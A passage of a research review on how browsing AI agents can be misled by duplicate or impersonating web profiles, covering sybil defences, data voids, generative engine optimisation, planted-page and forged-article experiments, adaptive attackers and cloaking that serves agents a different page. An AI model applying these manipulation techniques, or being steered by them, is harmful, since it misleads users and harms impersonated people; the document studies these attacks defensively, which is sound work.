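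Security tests often report only how often a model gives the attacker's answer, which can hide important differences. On the full set of 2,982 questions, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B both gave the attacker's answer about 21% of the time. But Qwen2.5-72B abstained on 36.0% of questions and made other errors on 23.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B abstained on 19.5% and made other errors on 41.0%. For someone hiring an illustrator, an agent that declines to choose is much better than one that sends the brief to a stranger. Part of the gap arose because a length limit cut off between 14% and 23% of GPT-OSS-120B's responses, and the scoring counted these as other errors.

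In a more realistic version of the test, the six planted passages had to compete with genuine ones for the ten places, and about four were selected on average. As a result, the share of questions on which the model gave the attacker's answer rose by 13.5 to 20.9 percentage points across the five models tested.

These models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o-mini, all much older than the best models of late 2026, and the comparison between identical and varied passages used only Qwen2.5-72B. The questions were about general facts, not about which profile belongs to a person. The models also had to answer from the passages they were given, whereas a browsing agent can open a page or search again. The results show that varied copies can defeat simple filters and mislead a model, but not how often a current agent would choose a duplicate.

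Similar problems arise with networks of social media accounts. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram, covering the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They added machine-written campaigns so that they knew which messages a detector should find. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out over time or dropped the links. Comparing the meaning of messages revealed loud campaigns, even multilingual ones. It missed quiet campaigns, and eleven portfolio sites that each publish a single biography would be a very quiet one.

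Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated version of Telegram in which language models wrote the ordinary messages too. Every detector failed there, because the background messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones. This was a flaw in the simulation, but a similar problem could arise on the real web. If honest illustrators all use the same few language models to write their biographies, a resemblance between two pages will be weaker evidence that one person made both.

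### Fake identities can vouch for each other

Fraudsters can manufacture endorsements as well as text, so checking who vouches for each page can also mislead an agent. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) analyses this problem in peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work or storage without a central server. These systems often store data on several machines so that no single hostile machine can destroy it, but this precaution fails if one machine has joined under several names. The term "sybil" comes from a book about a patient with sixteen personalities (Yu, *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, 2011).

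Douceur considered three ways a participant could learn that two identities belong to different parties. The participant could rely on a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or accept the word of other participants.

A direct test has to require something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Even then, an attacker with eleven times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as eleven participants. If the tests take place one after another, an attacker with one ordinary computer can pass as any number of participants by reusing it for each test.

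Vouching is no safer. Suppose a participant accepts any newcomer that three accepted identities recommend. An attacker who gets three fake identities accepted can then use them to recommend any number of others. Requiring ten recommendations would make the attack harder to start, but once ten fakes were in, adding more would take almost no effort. Ellison's fraudster could similarly have each duplicate link to the others as "my other portfolio".

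Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. The web is even easier to attack than the systems Douceur studied, because publishing another page doesn't require passing any test.

A trusted authority could solve the problem in principle. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority would have to ensure that each party received only one certificate, which in practice means checking manually or in person, and revoke any that were lost or stolen. Personhood credentials, which would certify that a distinct human is behind an account, would face the same difficulties. The agent needs much less to identify Ellison. Her publisher knows who she is because it has worked with her, so the agent can use the publisher's page as an anchor, a source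 outside the candidate's control from which it can trace identity.

### Limiting fakes by counting their links

Later researchers assumed that an attacker could create any number of identities and tried to limit how many a system would accept, mainly by using relationships between people. An attacker can freely connect fake accounts to each other, but connecting one to an honest user requires that user's cooperation. Researchers call a link between a fake account and an honest user an attack edge. A million fake accounts could have only ten attack edges connecting them to the rest of the network.

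This bottleneck shows up in random walks, which start at one user, move to a randomly chosen friend and repeat. A short walk from an honest user seldom reaches the fakes because few links lead there. Yu gives a bound for a network with n honest users and g attack edges. A walk of w steps from a randomly chosen honest user crosses an attack edge with a probability of at most

g × w / n

With a million honest users, 1,000 attack edges and a walk of 20 steps, the probability is at most 2%. The number of fakes doesn't appear in the formula, so creating more of them doesn't help the attacker.

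*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) turned this idea into a protocol. To check a stranger, a user compares a long walk from their own account with one from the stranger's, and accepts the stranger only if the walks meet. Walks that cross the same attack edge merge into a single path, and only a limited number of fakes can register along it. On an artificial network of a million users, SybilGuard still accepted about 2,000 fakes per attack edge.

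*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaces the long walk with many short ones and reduces the number of fakes accepted to about 10 for each relationship an attacker has with an honest user. An attacker would then need nearly 100,000 such relationships for the accepted fakes to outnumber the million honest users, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. The number of fakes accepted per relationship grows only with the logarithm of the number of honest users.

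The same paper proved that no method based on this property of networks can eliminate fakes entirely, because an attacker can always attach a few to each attack edge without noticeably changing the network. A small minority of fakes may be acceptable in a voting system, where they can't change the result, but a single accepted duplicate is enough to cause harm when someone is looking for Ellison.

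Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), adapted the approach for companies that run social networks and can see every friendship. Their system, SybilRank, gives a quantity of trust to some accounts that staff have checked. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends, so an account v ends the round with

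T(v) = sum of T(u) / d(u) over all friends u of v

where T(u) is the trust a friend held before the round and d(u) is that friend's number of friends. SybilRank stops after a few rounds, while most of the trust is still among honest users. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and puts the accounts with the lowest results forward for inspection.

Stopping the spread of trust early is essential. In the paper's example of nine accounts, every real account had more trust per friend than any fake after four rounds. After more than fifty rounds, trust had spread through the whole network and the difference had disappeared.

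The researchers tried SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's leading social network, with 11 million users. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts SybilRank ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension. Only about 5% of the user-reported accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected were fake. SybilRank did not suspend anyone automatically, because its ranking could still put real people among the suspects.

### From friendships to web links

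Web pages have links too, although these run in only one direction. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) uses them to separate reputable pages from pages designed to deceive search engines. People first check a small set of seed pages. TrustRank then passes trust from the good seeds to the pages they link to, and onward from those pages. The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

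Trust weakens with each link away from a checked page, because errors become more likely. Each page also divides its trust among its links, because people who link to hundreds of pages probably choose them less carefully. If one seed has two links and another has three, and both link to the same page, that page receives 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 of a unit before any reduction for distance. With fewer than 200 good seed sites, the researchers could filter out spam from a large part of a web crawl of 31 million sites.

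In the Ellison case, trust depends on the direction of the links. If the publisher's page is a seed and links to her site, her site gains trust. The duplicates can all link to the publisher, which may make them look well connected, but they gain no trust from doing so. They can also link to each other, but without a link from outside they have no trust to pass on.

TrustRank can also fail honest people. *Topical TrustRank* points out that the seed set may not cover enough of the web's subjects. If nobody has checked any pages about children's publishing, Ellison's site may score no higher than the duplicates. A low score could then mean only that the site is many links away from the trusted pages.

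### When links mislead

These methods all assume that honest people rarely link to fakes, but people do so fairly often. According to the paper that introduced *Íntegro*, another system for finding fake accounts, attackers can befriend many real users with simple social engineering. Íntegro therefore predicts which users are likely to fall for fakes and gives less weight to those users' friendships. When Boshmaf (2016) evaluated it at Tuenti, its precision (the share of flagged accounts that were fake) was up to ten times that of SybilRank.

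Impersonation makes the problem worse because a duplicate of Ellison can exploit the relationships she already has, while an invented stranger has to persuade people to become friends. Yu describes how an attacker might trick someone into connecting with an account opened in a friend's name. Yu's remedy is for the two people to confirm the connection through a separate channel, such as a phone call, but few people would do that before linking to an illustrator's portfolio.

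Gyöngyi and colleagues describe a similar trick in which spammers publish something useful, such as copies of software documentation, so that honest people will link to it. A duplicate with a well-organised gallery of Ellison's drawings could attract links from bloggers and fans in the same way, perhaps even more links than her own plain site.

Newcomers create the opposite problem because they are real people with few links. In tests of SybilLimit, the researchers removed users with fewer than five links, which in some sparse networks can exclude more than half of all users. Yu defends this by arguing that new users could still use the service and would need only a few connections before others treated them as honest. This may be reasonable for a backup service, but it would be hard on an illustrator whose first website has no incoming links.

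*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which detects fake new accounts on Facebook by looking at whom they send friend requests to and how those people respond. Even for users who had sent only a few requests, its AUC was above 0.9, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen fake account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one more than 90% of the time. A browsing agent can't use this method because it can't see who has sent or refused friend requests.

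Fakes also don't need to form an obvious group. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2014), Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network. Cao and colleagues report that a sample of 660,000 such accounts did not form tight-knit communities. Ellison's fraudster could likewise leave the duplicates unlinked, so they would look like separate sites that agree.

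Some detectors look for similar behaviour instead. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that genuine users usually behave somewhat differently from each other, so accounts that lack individuality may share an operator. But *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports that coordinated accounts now vary their posting intervals and adapt their language to imitate real communities.

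Other systems combine several kinds of evidence. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, which looks for machine-written reviews and coordinated attacks by analyzing both the meaning of each text and the network of connections around it. Accounts that post at the same times and write in similar ways are more suspicious than accounts that do only one. A fraudster would have to disguise both timing and style, but the method needs many posts and connections, and a static portfolio provides few of either.

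Reported accuracy can also mislead. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that tests of bot detectors often produce inflated scores because they compare bots with randomly chosen users, who are easy to tell apart from bots. It recommends comparing bots with real people who post just as often. A test of browsing agents would need similarly close comparisons, because an agent that could distinguish Ellison from randomly chosen namesakes might still fail against a copy of her site.

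An agent also sees far less than the company that runs a social network. SybilRank needs the whole friendship graph, but an agent may see ten search results and open a few. It usually can't tell whether two accounts log in from the same computer, and it will miss most of the links between pages. With so little information, it can't reliably label each page as real or fake.

An agent may not have to identify the fake profiles. *Exploring the Design Space of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (2012) distinguishes sybil detection, which tries to identify fakes, from sybil tolerance, which limits how much influence an attacker gains by creating more identities. An agent could apply sybil tolerance by giving pages no extra weight for agreeing unless it has some reason to think they are independent. A fraudster would then gain little by making eleven duplicates instead of one, even if the agent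 never identified the fakes.

The agent would still have to choose a starting point. Yu points out that a network of honest users and a network of fakes can look exactly alike, so the links alone may not show which is which. SybilLimit starts from the user doing the checking and treats that user as honest. A browsing agent could start from the publisher's page and follow its links. If it starts from the top search result instead, that page may be one of the duplicates, and its links may lead only to the others.

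## How does search ranking decide which profile an agent believes?

A search engine selects and ranks a few pages before an agent compares candidate profiles. The results may omit Ellison's own site, or they may put a duplicate first, and the agent may open it, find an email address and stop looking. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately. Some published pages on the open web to see whether AI systems would find and cite them, while others inserted false pages into an agent's search results to see whether the agent would accept them. Applying either kind of result to Ellison is an inference.

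### How a page gets into an answer

An AI system first decides whether to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 825 of them, Grok-4.3 for 766, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584 and GPT-5.3-chat for 140. A model that doesn't search can rely only on its training, which probably won't help with Ellison.

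A model that does search rewrites the request as one or more short queries. In conversations donated to the same study by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 terms, but almost all the queries had fewer than 15. A short query may leave out the detail that identifies the right person, as "Mara Ellison illustrator contact" leaves out the picture book.

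The search engine then scores pages against the query, often by combining two methods. Keyword matching gives higher scores to pages that contain the query's words, with more weight on rarer words. The other method compares embeddings, so it can also find pages that use different words. Neither method takes into account who wrote a page, so a word-for-word copy of Ellison's site gets the same score as the original. Commercial search engines also use information that can distinguish the original from the copy, such as the links that point to each site.

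After this first selection, many AI search systems use another program, called a reranker, to score the pages again for relevance and credibility. A language model then writes the answer from the passages that remain. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence, but only as observed from outside, because the companies disclose little about how they choose sources.

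A page can influence an answer without being linked in it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) calls a page "cited" if the answer includes both its content and a link to it, "used" if only the content appears, and "listed" if only the link does. Amani and colleagues found that some claims in chatbots' answers came from search results that the chatbots hadn't cited. A user who checks every link in a recommendation may therefore never see the page that supplied Ellison's supposed address.

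### The sites that AI systems prefer

Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites, but a few sites received a large share. Wenxin, from the Chinese company Baidu, took 70.8% of its citations from its 20 most-cited sites. DeepSeek's citations were the least concentrated, with 20.5% going to its top 20.

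The platforms favoured different sites, and on average two platforms shared only about six or seven of their top 20. Some strongly favoured sites owned by their parent company. Sites owned by Wenxin's parent, Baidu, received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, 13.7 times their share on the other platforms. Doubao cited sites owned by its parent, ByteDance, 13.5 times as often as other platforms did. Whether an agent finds a profile may therefore depend partly on which company hosts it and which runs the search.

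Sites that AI systems often cite may let almost anyone publish. Of the ten sites each AI platform cited most, between six and ten accepted posts from ordinary users. Liu and colleagues tried opening accounts and posting on 22 publishing services, and found low or moderate barriers to both on 15 of them.

The choice of site made a large difference in their next experiment. They wrote five pairs of closely matched articles about obscure places and published one article from each pair on a service that AI platforms often cited and the other on a service they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited service always appeared in AI answers first. The researchers then added more posts on the other services. The most successful of those services needed 20 posts before any AI platform cited one. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts produced no citations within a week.

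This could put Ellison at a disadvantage, because her portfolio is on her own site, while the fraudster can put a copy on any service that AI platforms already cite. But we can't tell from the experiment how many posts on one site have the same effect as one post on another, because the topics and services varied together. A week is also a short time, and an older site with links from elsewhere would probably do better than a new one.

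### Generative engine optimisation

Search engine optimisation means trying to move a page up the search results so that more people click on it. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means writing and placing pages so that AI systems cite them or repeat their contents. Much of it is ordinary marketing, and the pages may be entirely accurate. But a fraudster can also use GEO to influence the answers an AI system gives to people who never visit the fraudster's site.

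The two kinds of optimisation overlap, because an AI system can't cite a page that its search engine hasn't found. GEO also deals with the next step, when the model picks a few passages from the pages it has retrieved. According to Guerra and colleagues, the researchers who coined the term found that adding citations to a page that ranked fifth could increase its presence in AI answers by up to 115.1%, though this was the largest effect and not a typical one.

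Guerra and colleagues studied what distinguished the pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited from those it did not. Using 282 difficult search questions from an existing benchmark, they compared 894 relevant pages that ChatGPT had retrieved with 4,153 that it had not. Concrete, evidence-like content was associated with both retrieval and citation, but polished writing was not. For example, pages that used specialist terms accurately had 2.26 times the odds of retrieval.

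Pages with clear provenance, such as a named author, an affiliation and contact details, had slightly lower odds of retrieval (odds ratio 0.88) and showed no clear difference in how often ChatGPT cited them. The results give no sign that ChatGPT's search favoured pages that make clear who is responsible for them, but they are correlations, so they don't show that adding an author's name makes a page harder to find.

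People can also pay for GEO. Liu and colleagues identified 13 companies that advertised such services, though they considered two only loosely related. They paid one provider $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes, it had published 13 posts. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of them and repeated details the researchers had made up. An impostor could therefore buy this work instead of learning how to do it, although a single purchase on a subject with no competing pages doesn't show how often such services succeed.

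Publishing more posts increased citations, but less than proportionally. When Liu and colleagues published a single post about an invented topic on one service, the ten platforms' answers cited it 24 times in total. When they published 20 posts about a similar topic, the total was 128, about five times as many. The comparison is rough because the topics differed.

In another test, the researchers removed all their articles after 11 days, but Doubao still cited the deleted material about an invented concept on each of the next four days. If Ellison persuaded a hosting company to take down a duplicate, an agent might still get the fraudster's address from an old copy in a search index.

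### When almost nothing else exists

A false page is easiest to promote when it has little competition. A data void is a search term for which little or no reliable material exists, so whoever publishes on it can supply most of the results. Golebiewski and boyd described the problem in conventional search engines, where people can see that the results are few or odd. An AI answer may hide those signs by turning one obscure page into a confident paragraph.

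Guerra and colleagues tested this with 56 harmless false claims, such as a made-up reason why small aircraft at an air show were painted red. They published one page about each claim and, 25 days later, asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about it. They gave each system a neutral, an enthusiastic and a sceptical version of every question, which produced 504 responses.

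The planted page was cited, used or listed in 31% of the responses, but this rate depended heavily on where the page was hosted. High-visibility pages were on a website more than six years old that other sites already linked to. Medium-visibility pages were on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google, and low-visibility pages were on new sites that they had left for search engines to discover.

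| Visibility | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (20 pages) | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| Medium (21 pages) | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| Low (15 pages) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the low-visibility pages, the overall success rate was 42.3%. Features associated with GEO made no large difference, but only ten pages lacked them, so the study could have missed a smaller effect.

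"Success" here includes responses that cited the page while doubting it, so it doesn't always mean that the system endorsed the claim. Of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page's content, 26.8% included a warning or an expression of doubt. The other 109, about 22% of all 504 responses, repeated the content without either.

Asking sceptical questions did little to keep planted pages out of the responses. The pages appeared in 28% of responses to sceptical questions, 31% of responses to neutral ones and 34% of responses to enthusiastic ones. These differences could be due to chance, and the analysis ruled out an effect large enough to halve or double the odds of a planted page appearing. Sceptical questions did make warnings more common. Across the three systems, 41% of the responses that repeated a planted page's content after a sceptical question included a warning, compared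 with 16% after a neutral one.

Adding words from the planted page to the question seemed to increase the attack's success rate, which went from 32.1% to 39.3% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from 28.6% to 39.3% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 32.1% to 37.5% for Sonar Pro. The added words represented phrases that a user might have picked up from whoever was spreading the claim. A browsing agent could also introduce such words itself if it reuses words from earlier results in its searches.

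A private person's name is probably often a data void, or close to one. Few people have much reliable material about them online, so a handful of new pages could make up most of the results for a name. Ellison has her own site and the publisher's page, more than many people have. Guerra and colleagues didn't test whether private people's names are data voids, and they deliberately avoided making claims about real people.

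Search results for a name can also include enough reliable material to answer one question but not another. The publisher's page may confirm Ellison's career without giving her email address. An agent looking for her biography would then find a source the fraudster doesn't control, but an agent looking for her contact details might find only her own site and the duplicates.

More search results don't always help. If the muralist is well known, a search for "Mara Ellison" may return many accurate pages about her instead of the woman the agent is looking for. The agent might then add "illustrator" to the query, which would remove most of the muralist's pages but make the duplicates more prominent.

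### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little effort it can take to fill a data void. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs, as he reported in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota championship that never took place. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that the subject was easy to dominate because search interest in it was flat.

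Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude "wasn't fooled", according to Germain, who didn't specify which versions of the systems he used. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke. Germain then added that it was not satire, and for a while the systems seemed to take it more seriously. This informal demonstration doesn't show why Claude wasn't fooled or whether it would be in another test.

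Germain published a false claim about himself on a site he controlled, so he wasn't impersonating anyone. His list also included real journalists who had agreed to take part, so the site contained claims about people who didn't control it. The same is true of a duplicate of Ellison's site, except that she hasn't given permission.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to replace his claim by publishing an article that ranked her first. The chatbot they checked still named Germain. He thought this was mainly because several other pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he was right, a warning about Ellison's duplicates could make them more prominent by repeating the false details.

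Google told Germain that its ranking systems kept search results 99% free of spam and that it was working to address attempts to manipulate them. OpenAI also said it took steps against covert efforts to influence its tools. In June 2026, Google began a spam update that covered manipulation of AI answers (Southern, 2026, *Google Spam Update Rolls Out, AI Manipulation In Scope*). A day later, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) discussed a Cornell Tech paper on why such a rule is hard to enforce at the source.

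Google seems to be getting better at handling one common tactic, in which a company publishes a list of the best products and puts its own first. Lily Ray, the search specialist who gave Germain the idea for his experiment, found that citations of such lists in AI Overviews had fallen by 38% (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). Of the AI answers that did cite one, 83% didn't mention the company that had ranked itself first.

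Google's John Mueller has said that the company's systems will eventually catch up with tactics of this kind (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). But a system that learns to discount self-promoting lists won't necessarily detect a duplicate of Ellison's portfolio. The duplicate contains no such list and looks like the ordinary illustrator's site it was copied from.

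### One false article in first place

Once a false page is among the results, the agent can still reject it by comparing it with others. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested how well agents do this, using 587 questions about four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The people, laws and organisations were fictional, so a model couldn't rely on what it had learned in training.

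Six OpenAI models answered each question ten times with normal search results and ten times with one false article added at the top of the first set of results. The article contradicted the correct answer with invented figures, studies or quotations. The agents could still reach all the accurate articles and had up to 100 rounds to search and read. Their instructions were to be sceptical and check several sources.

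| Model | Correct with normal results | Correct with a false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two smallest models answered almost none of the questions correctly even with normal search results, so their scores show little about the false article's effect. The other four lost about two-thirds to six-sevenths of their correct answers.

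The agents did little extra checking when their sources conflicted. GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 search and reading calls per question with normal results and 6.61 with the false article. The models also remained highly confident. In one example, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and gave its answer with 90% confidence.

GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still chose the false figure. In one such case, the false article called the correct figure a common mistake, which gave the model a reason to dismiss the accurate articles. A duplicate could do the same by warning visitors that other sites using Ellison's name are fake.

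People did much better on a small sample. Using the same search tool, they answered 98% of 50 questions correctly with normal results and 93% with the false article. This shows that the questions were answerable, but it is not a full comparison between people and models. All 50 questions came from one world, and each was answered under both conditions, so some participants may have remembered useful information from the first time.

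The experiment also can't separate the effect of first place from the effect of the article. Shah and Ozgur suspect that the agents gave too much weight to the top result, but they didn't test the same article in fifth or tenth place. A convincing article written to contradict the correct answer might have misled the models at those ranks too. All six models are much older than the best models of late 2026, which may check their sources more carefully.

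Even if newer agents do better, the obvious lesson from this test doesn't fully apply to Ellison, because in the invented worlds several articles typically supported the truth and only one supported the lie. One question was about the maximum fine under a fictional law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million, and only the false one gave $8.7 million. An agent could have answered correctly by choosing the most common figure.

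With eleven duplicates and one real site, the numbers are reversed, and an agent that has learned to reject unsupported claims would reject Ellison's correct address. Seeking corroboration is good advice only if the sources are independent. The Synthetic Web Benchmark doesn't test whether agents check for independence, so an agent could score well on it and still choose a duplicate.

### Attackers who learn from failure

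The false articles in that experiment stayed the same whatever the agents did, but a real fraudster could search for Ellison with the same agents the victims use and keep changing the duplicates until one worked. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that works in a similar way, comparing its successful and failed attempts to mislead an agent, revising its methods and keeping the ones that work best.

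The researchers tested five models on three sets of 100 questions that require combining facts from several pages. They ran the tests in a closed environment and inserted the forged material directly into the search results, so the attacker didn't have to get it indexed. They marked an answer correct only if it was right and the forgery hadn't affected the agent's reasoning.

The table shows results for one set, HotpotQA, after the attacker's first round of revisions. In the last column, the agents had received a description of the attacker's current methods.

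| Model | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Accepted the forgery | Couldn't resolve the conflict | Correct under attack after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 90% | 28% | 48% | 23% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 20% | 20% | 59% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 11% | 24% | 65% | 11% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 45% | 8% | 29% | 50% |
| GLM-5.1 | 92% | 30% | 12% | 57% | 82% |

Every model except Qwen-Turbo was more likely to get stuck between conflicting sources than to accept the forgery. Getting stuck is the safer failure for a user trying to hire Ellison, but someone who only wants to stop clients from finding her might be satisfied with either result.

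The warning helped GLM-5.1 greatly but made little or no difference to most of the other models. After two more rounds of revisions, each with an updated warning, GLM-5.1 still answered 82% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. It was less resistant on the other two sets, where it answered 46% and 53% correctly, compared with 74% and 82% without an attack. A general instruction to beware of fake profiles would probably help less, because it would give an agent much less information than these warnings did.

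Adapting also made the attack more effective than two existing methods that used fixed rules. When agents had no warning or an out-of-date one, the adaptive attacker misled or stalled them 64–75% of the time, depending on the round, across all five models and three sets of questions. The fixed methods did so 56% and 21% of the time.

One of the attacker's early methods was to supply contradictory stories, but agents could resolve the contradictions by checking further. A later version forged several documents that all supported the same false claim, so they looked like independent confirmation. This is roughly the strategy Ellison's fraudster used. The published success rates combine all the attacker's methods, so they don't show how much this false consensus contributed.

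### A different page for the agent

Cloaking is possible because software normally identifies itself when it requests a page, which lets a website send different content to different visitors. Varying the content has legitimate uses, such as adapting a page for a phone, but people have long used it to deceive search engines.

SPLX, a company that sells security products for AI systems, tested whether a website can mislead AI agents by showing them a different page from the one people see. SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a portfolio site for an invented designer from Portland, Oregon, called Zerphina Quortane. Human visitors saw an ordinary professional biography, while AI systems received a page that accused her of sabotaging products and behaving unethically. Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can search the web and open pages, repeated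 the accusations, as did other AI tools. Neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity detected that there were two versions.

SPLX then asked Atlas to rate five invented job applicants from their online résumés. Four of the applicants had résumé pages that were the same for people and AI systems. The fifth, Natalie Carter, had an ordinary résumé for people and an exaggerated one for AI systems. Atlas gave her 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the versions that people saw, she scored 26 and came last, while the other four scores didn't change.

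The model may have evaluated both résumés reasonably, since the one it received online contained more impressive claims. The error was in treating that page as the one everyone else saw. The test covered only one job and one altered résumé, and SPLX has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the danger. The test shows that cloaking can change an agent's choice, but not how often websites use it this way or whether it would still work on current agents.

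Cloaking could make Ellison's duplicates much harder to discover. The fraudster could show human visitors an unfinished page with no name on it and send agents a complete copy of her portfolio. If Ellison searched for her own name and opened the page, she would see nothing to complain about. A duplicate could also show agents Ellison's real address, so that its contact details matched the publisher's, and show the fraudster's address to the user who clicked on the link.

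An agent could check for cloaking by opening the page again without identifying itself as an AI system and comparing the two versions. That would have revealed the difference in both of SPLX's tests. But it wouldn't show who runs the page, and a duplicate profile that showed every visitor the same content would pass.

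## Which signs of authority do agents trust, and how are they faked?

An agent that has found several candidate profiles can't investigate everything on them, so it may rely on authority signals, which are features that people or software take as signs of reliability. Badges, large followings, known publishers' names and high search rankings are all quick to notice. Such a signal is useful only while fraudsters can't easily forge or buy it.

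Researchers have tested which sources language models favour when documents disagree and which websites agents prefer when they choose products, hotels or papers. None of these experiments involved competing profiles of the same person.

### How models rank sources that disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much a source's name alone changes a model's answer. They changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, for 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other entities. This produced 7,440 pairs of equally plausible tables that conflicted on a single fact. Because the entities were fictional, models couldn't answer from what they had learned in training.

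The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources of four types. These were government agencies such as a town's civil registry, newspapers, named private individuals, and social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505. They asked 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) which version of the fact was correct. For each pair, they calculated

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

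where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the first table's answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives a 55% probability to one of two birth years for Ellison when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 75% when that year comes from a civil registry and the other from a social media user, the source preference is 20 percentage points. The subtraction removes any leaning the model already had towards one answer. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position.

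Every model preferred a table with a source to one without, even when the source was a random username. When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both types of institution to both types of individual. All the models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects on the models' preferences.

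The sources didn't exist, so they had no track records for the models to use. The models were responding to the kind of name they saw. Judging a source this way may be sensible when a reliable system has supplied the name, but a fraudster can type "civil registry" as easily as a username.

A model's stated preferences among sources don't reliably predict its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked all 13 models about 15 contrasts between sources, such as whether an older or a younger person was more credible. In 139 of the 195 cases, the models stated a stronger preference than their behaviour showed, in the same direction, and in 38 they stated a clear preference in the opposite direction.

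Most of the models also rarely declined to choose. In one test, the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option. When neither table had a source, the models had no good reason to prefer either, but OLMo-2 32B gave this option an average probability of 0.2%. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest, 59.4%. That fell to 45.8% when the tables had sources, although the probability rose slightly for other models.

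### Repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues next gave the least trusted type of source an advantage in numbers. In three arrangements, a government agency supported one answer and social media users supported the other. The table shows how much each arrangement changed the models' average preference, compared with a single table from each side.

| How the social media answer appeared | Average change | Which side the models then preferred |
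|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

Naming two users above one table made little difference, but showing a second copy of the table from the same user reversed the ranking. The models were apparently responding to repeated text rather than to the number of users who vouched for it.

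This matters for Ellison even if the agent knows one person made all eleven duplicates, because the fraudster's email address would still appear eleven times in its notes. A single duplicate might have a similar effect if it kept turning up in searches. The experiment used exact copies in a short prompt, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be over a long search.

The researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition. This strengthened the Qwen models' original source preferences but usually didn't fully restore the ranking.

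Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues made two copies of a small model, Gemma-3-4B. They left one copy, the teacher, unchanged and trained the other, the student, to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. Training reduced the quantity

L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

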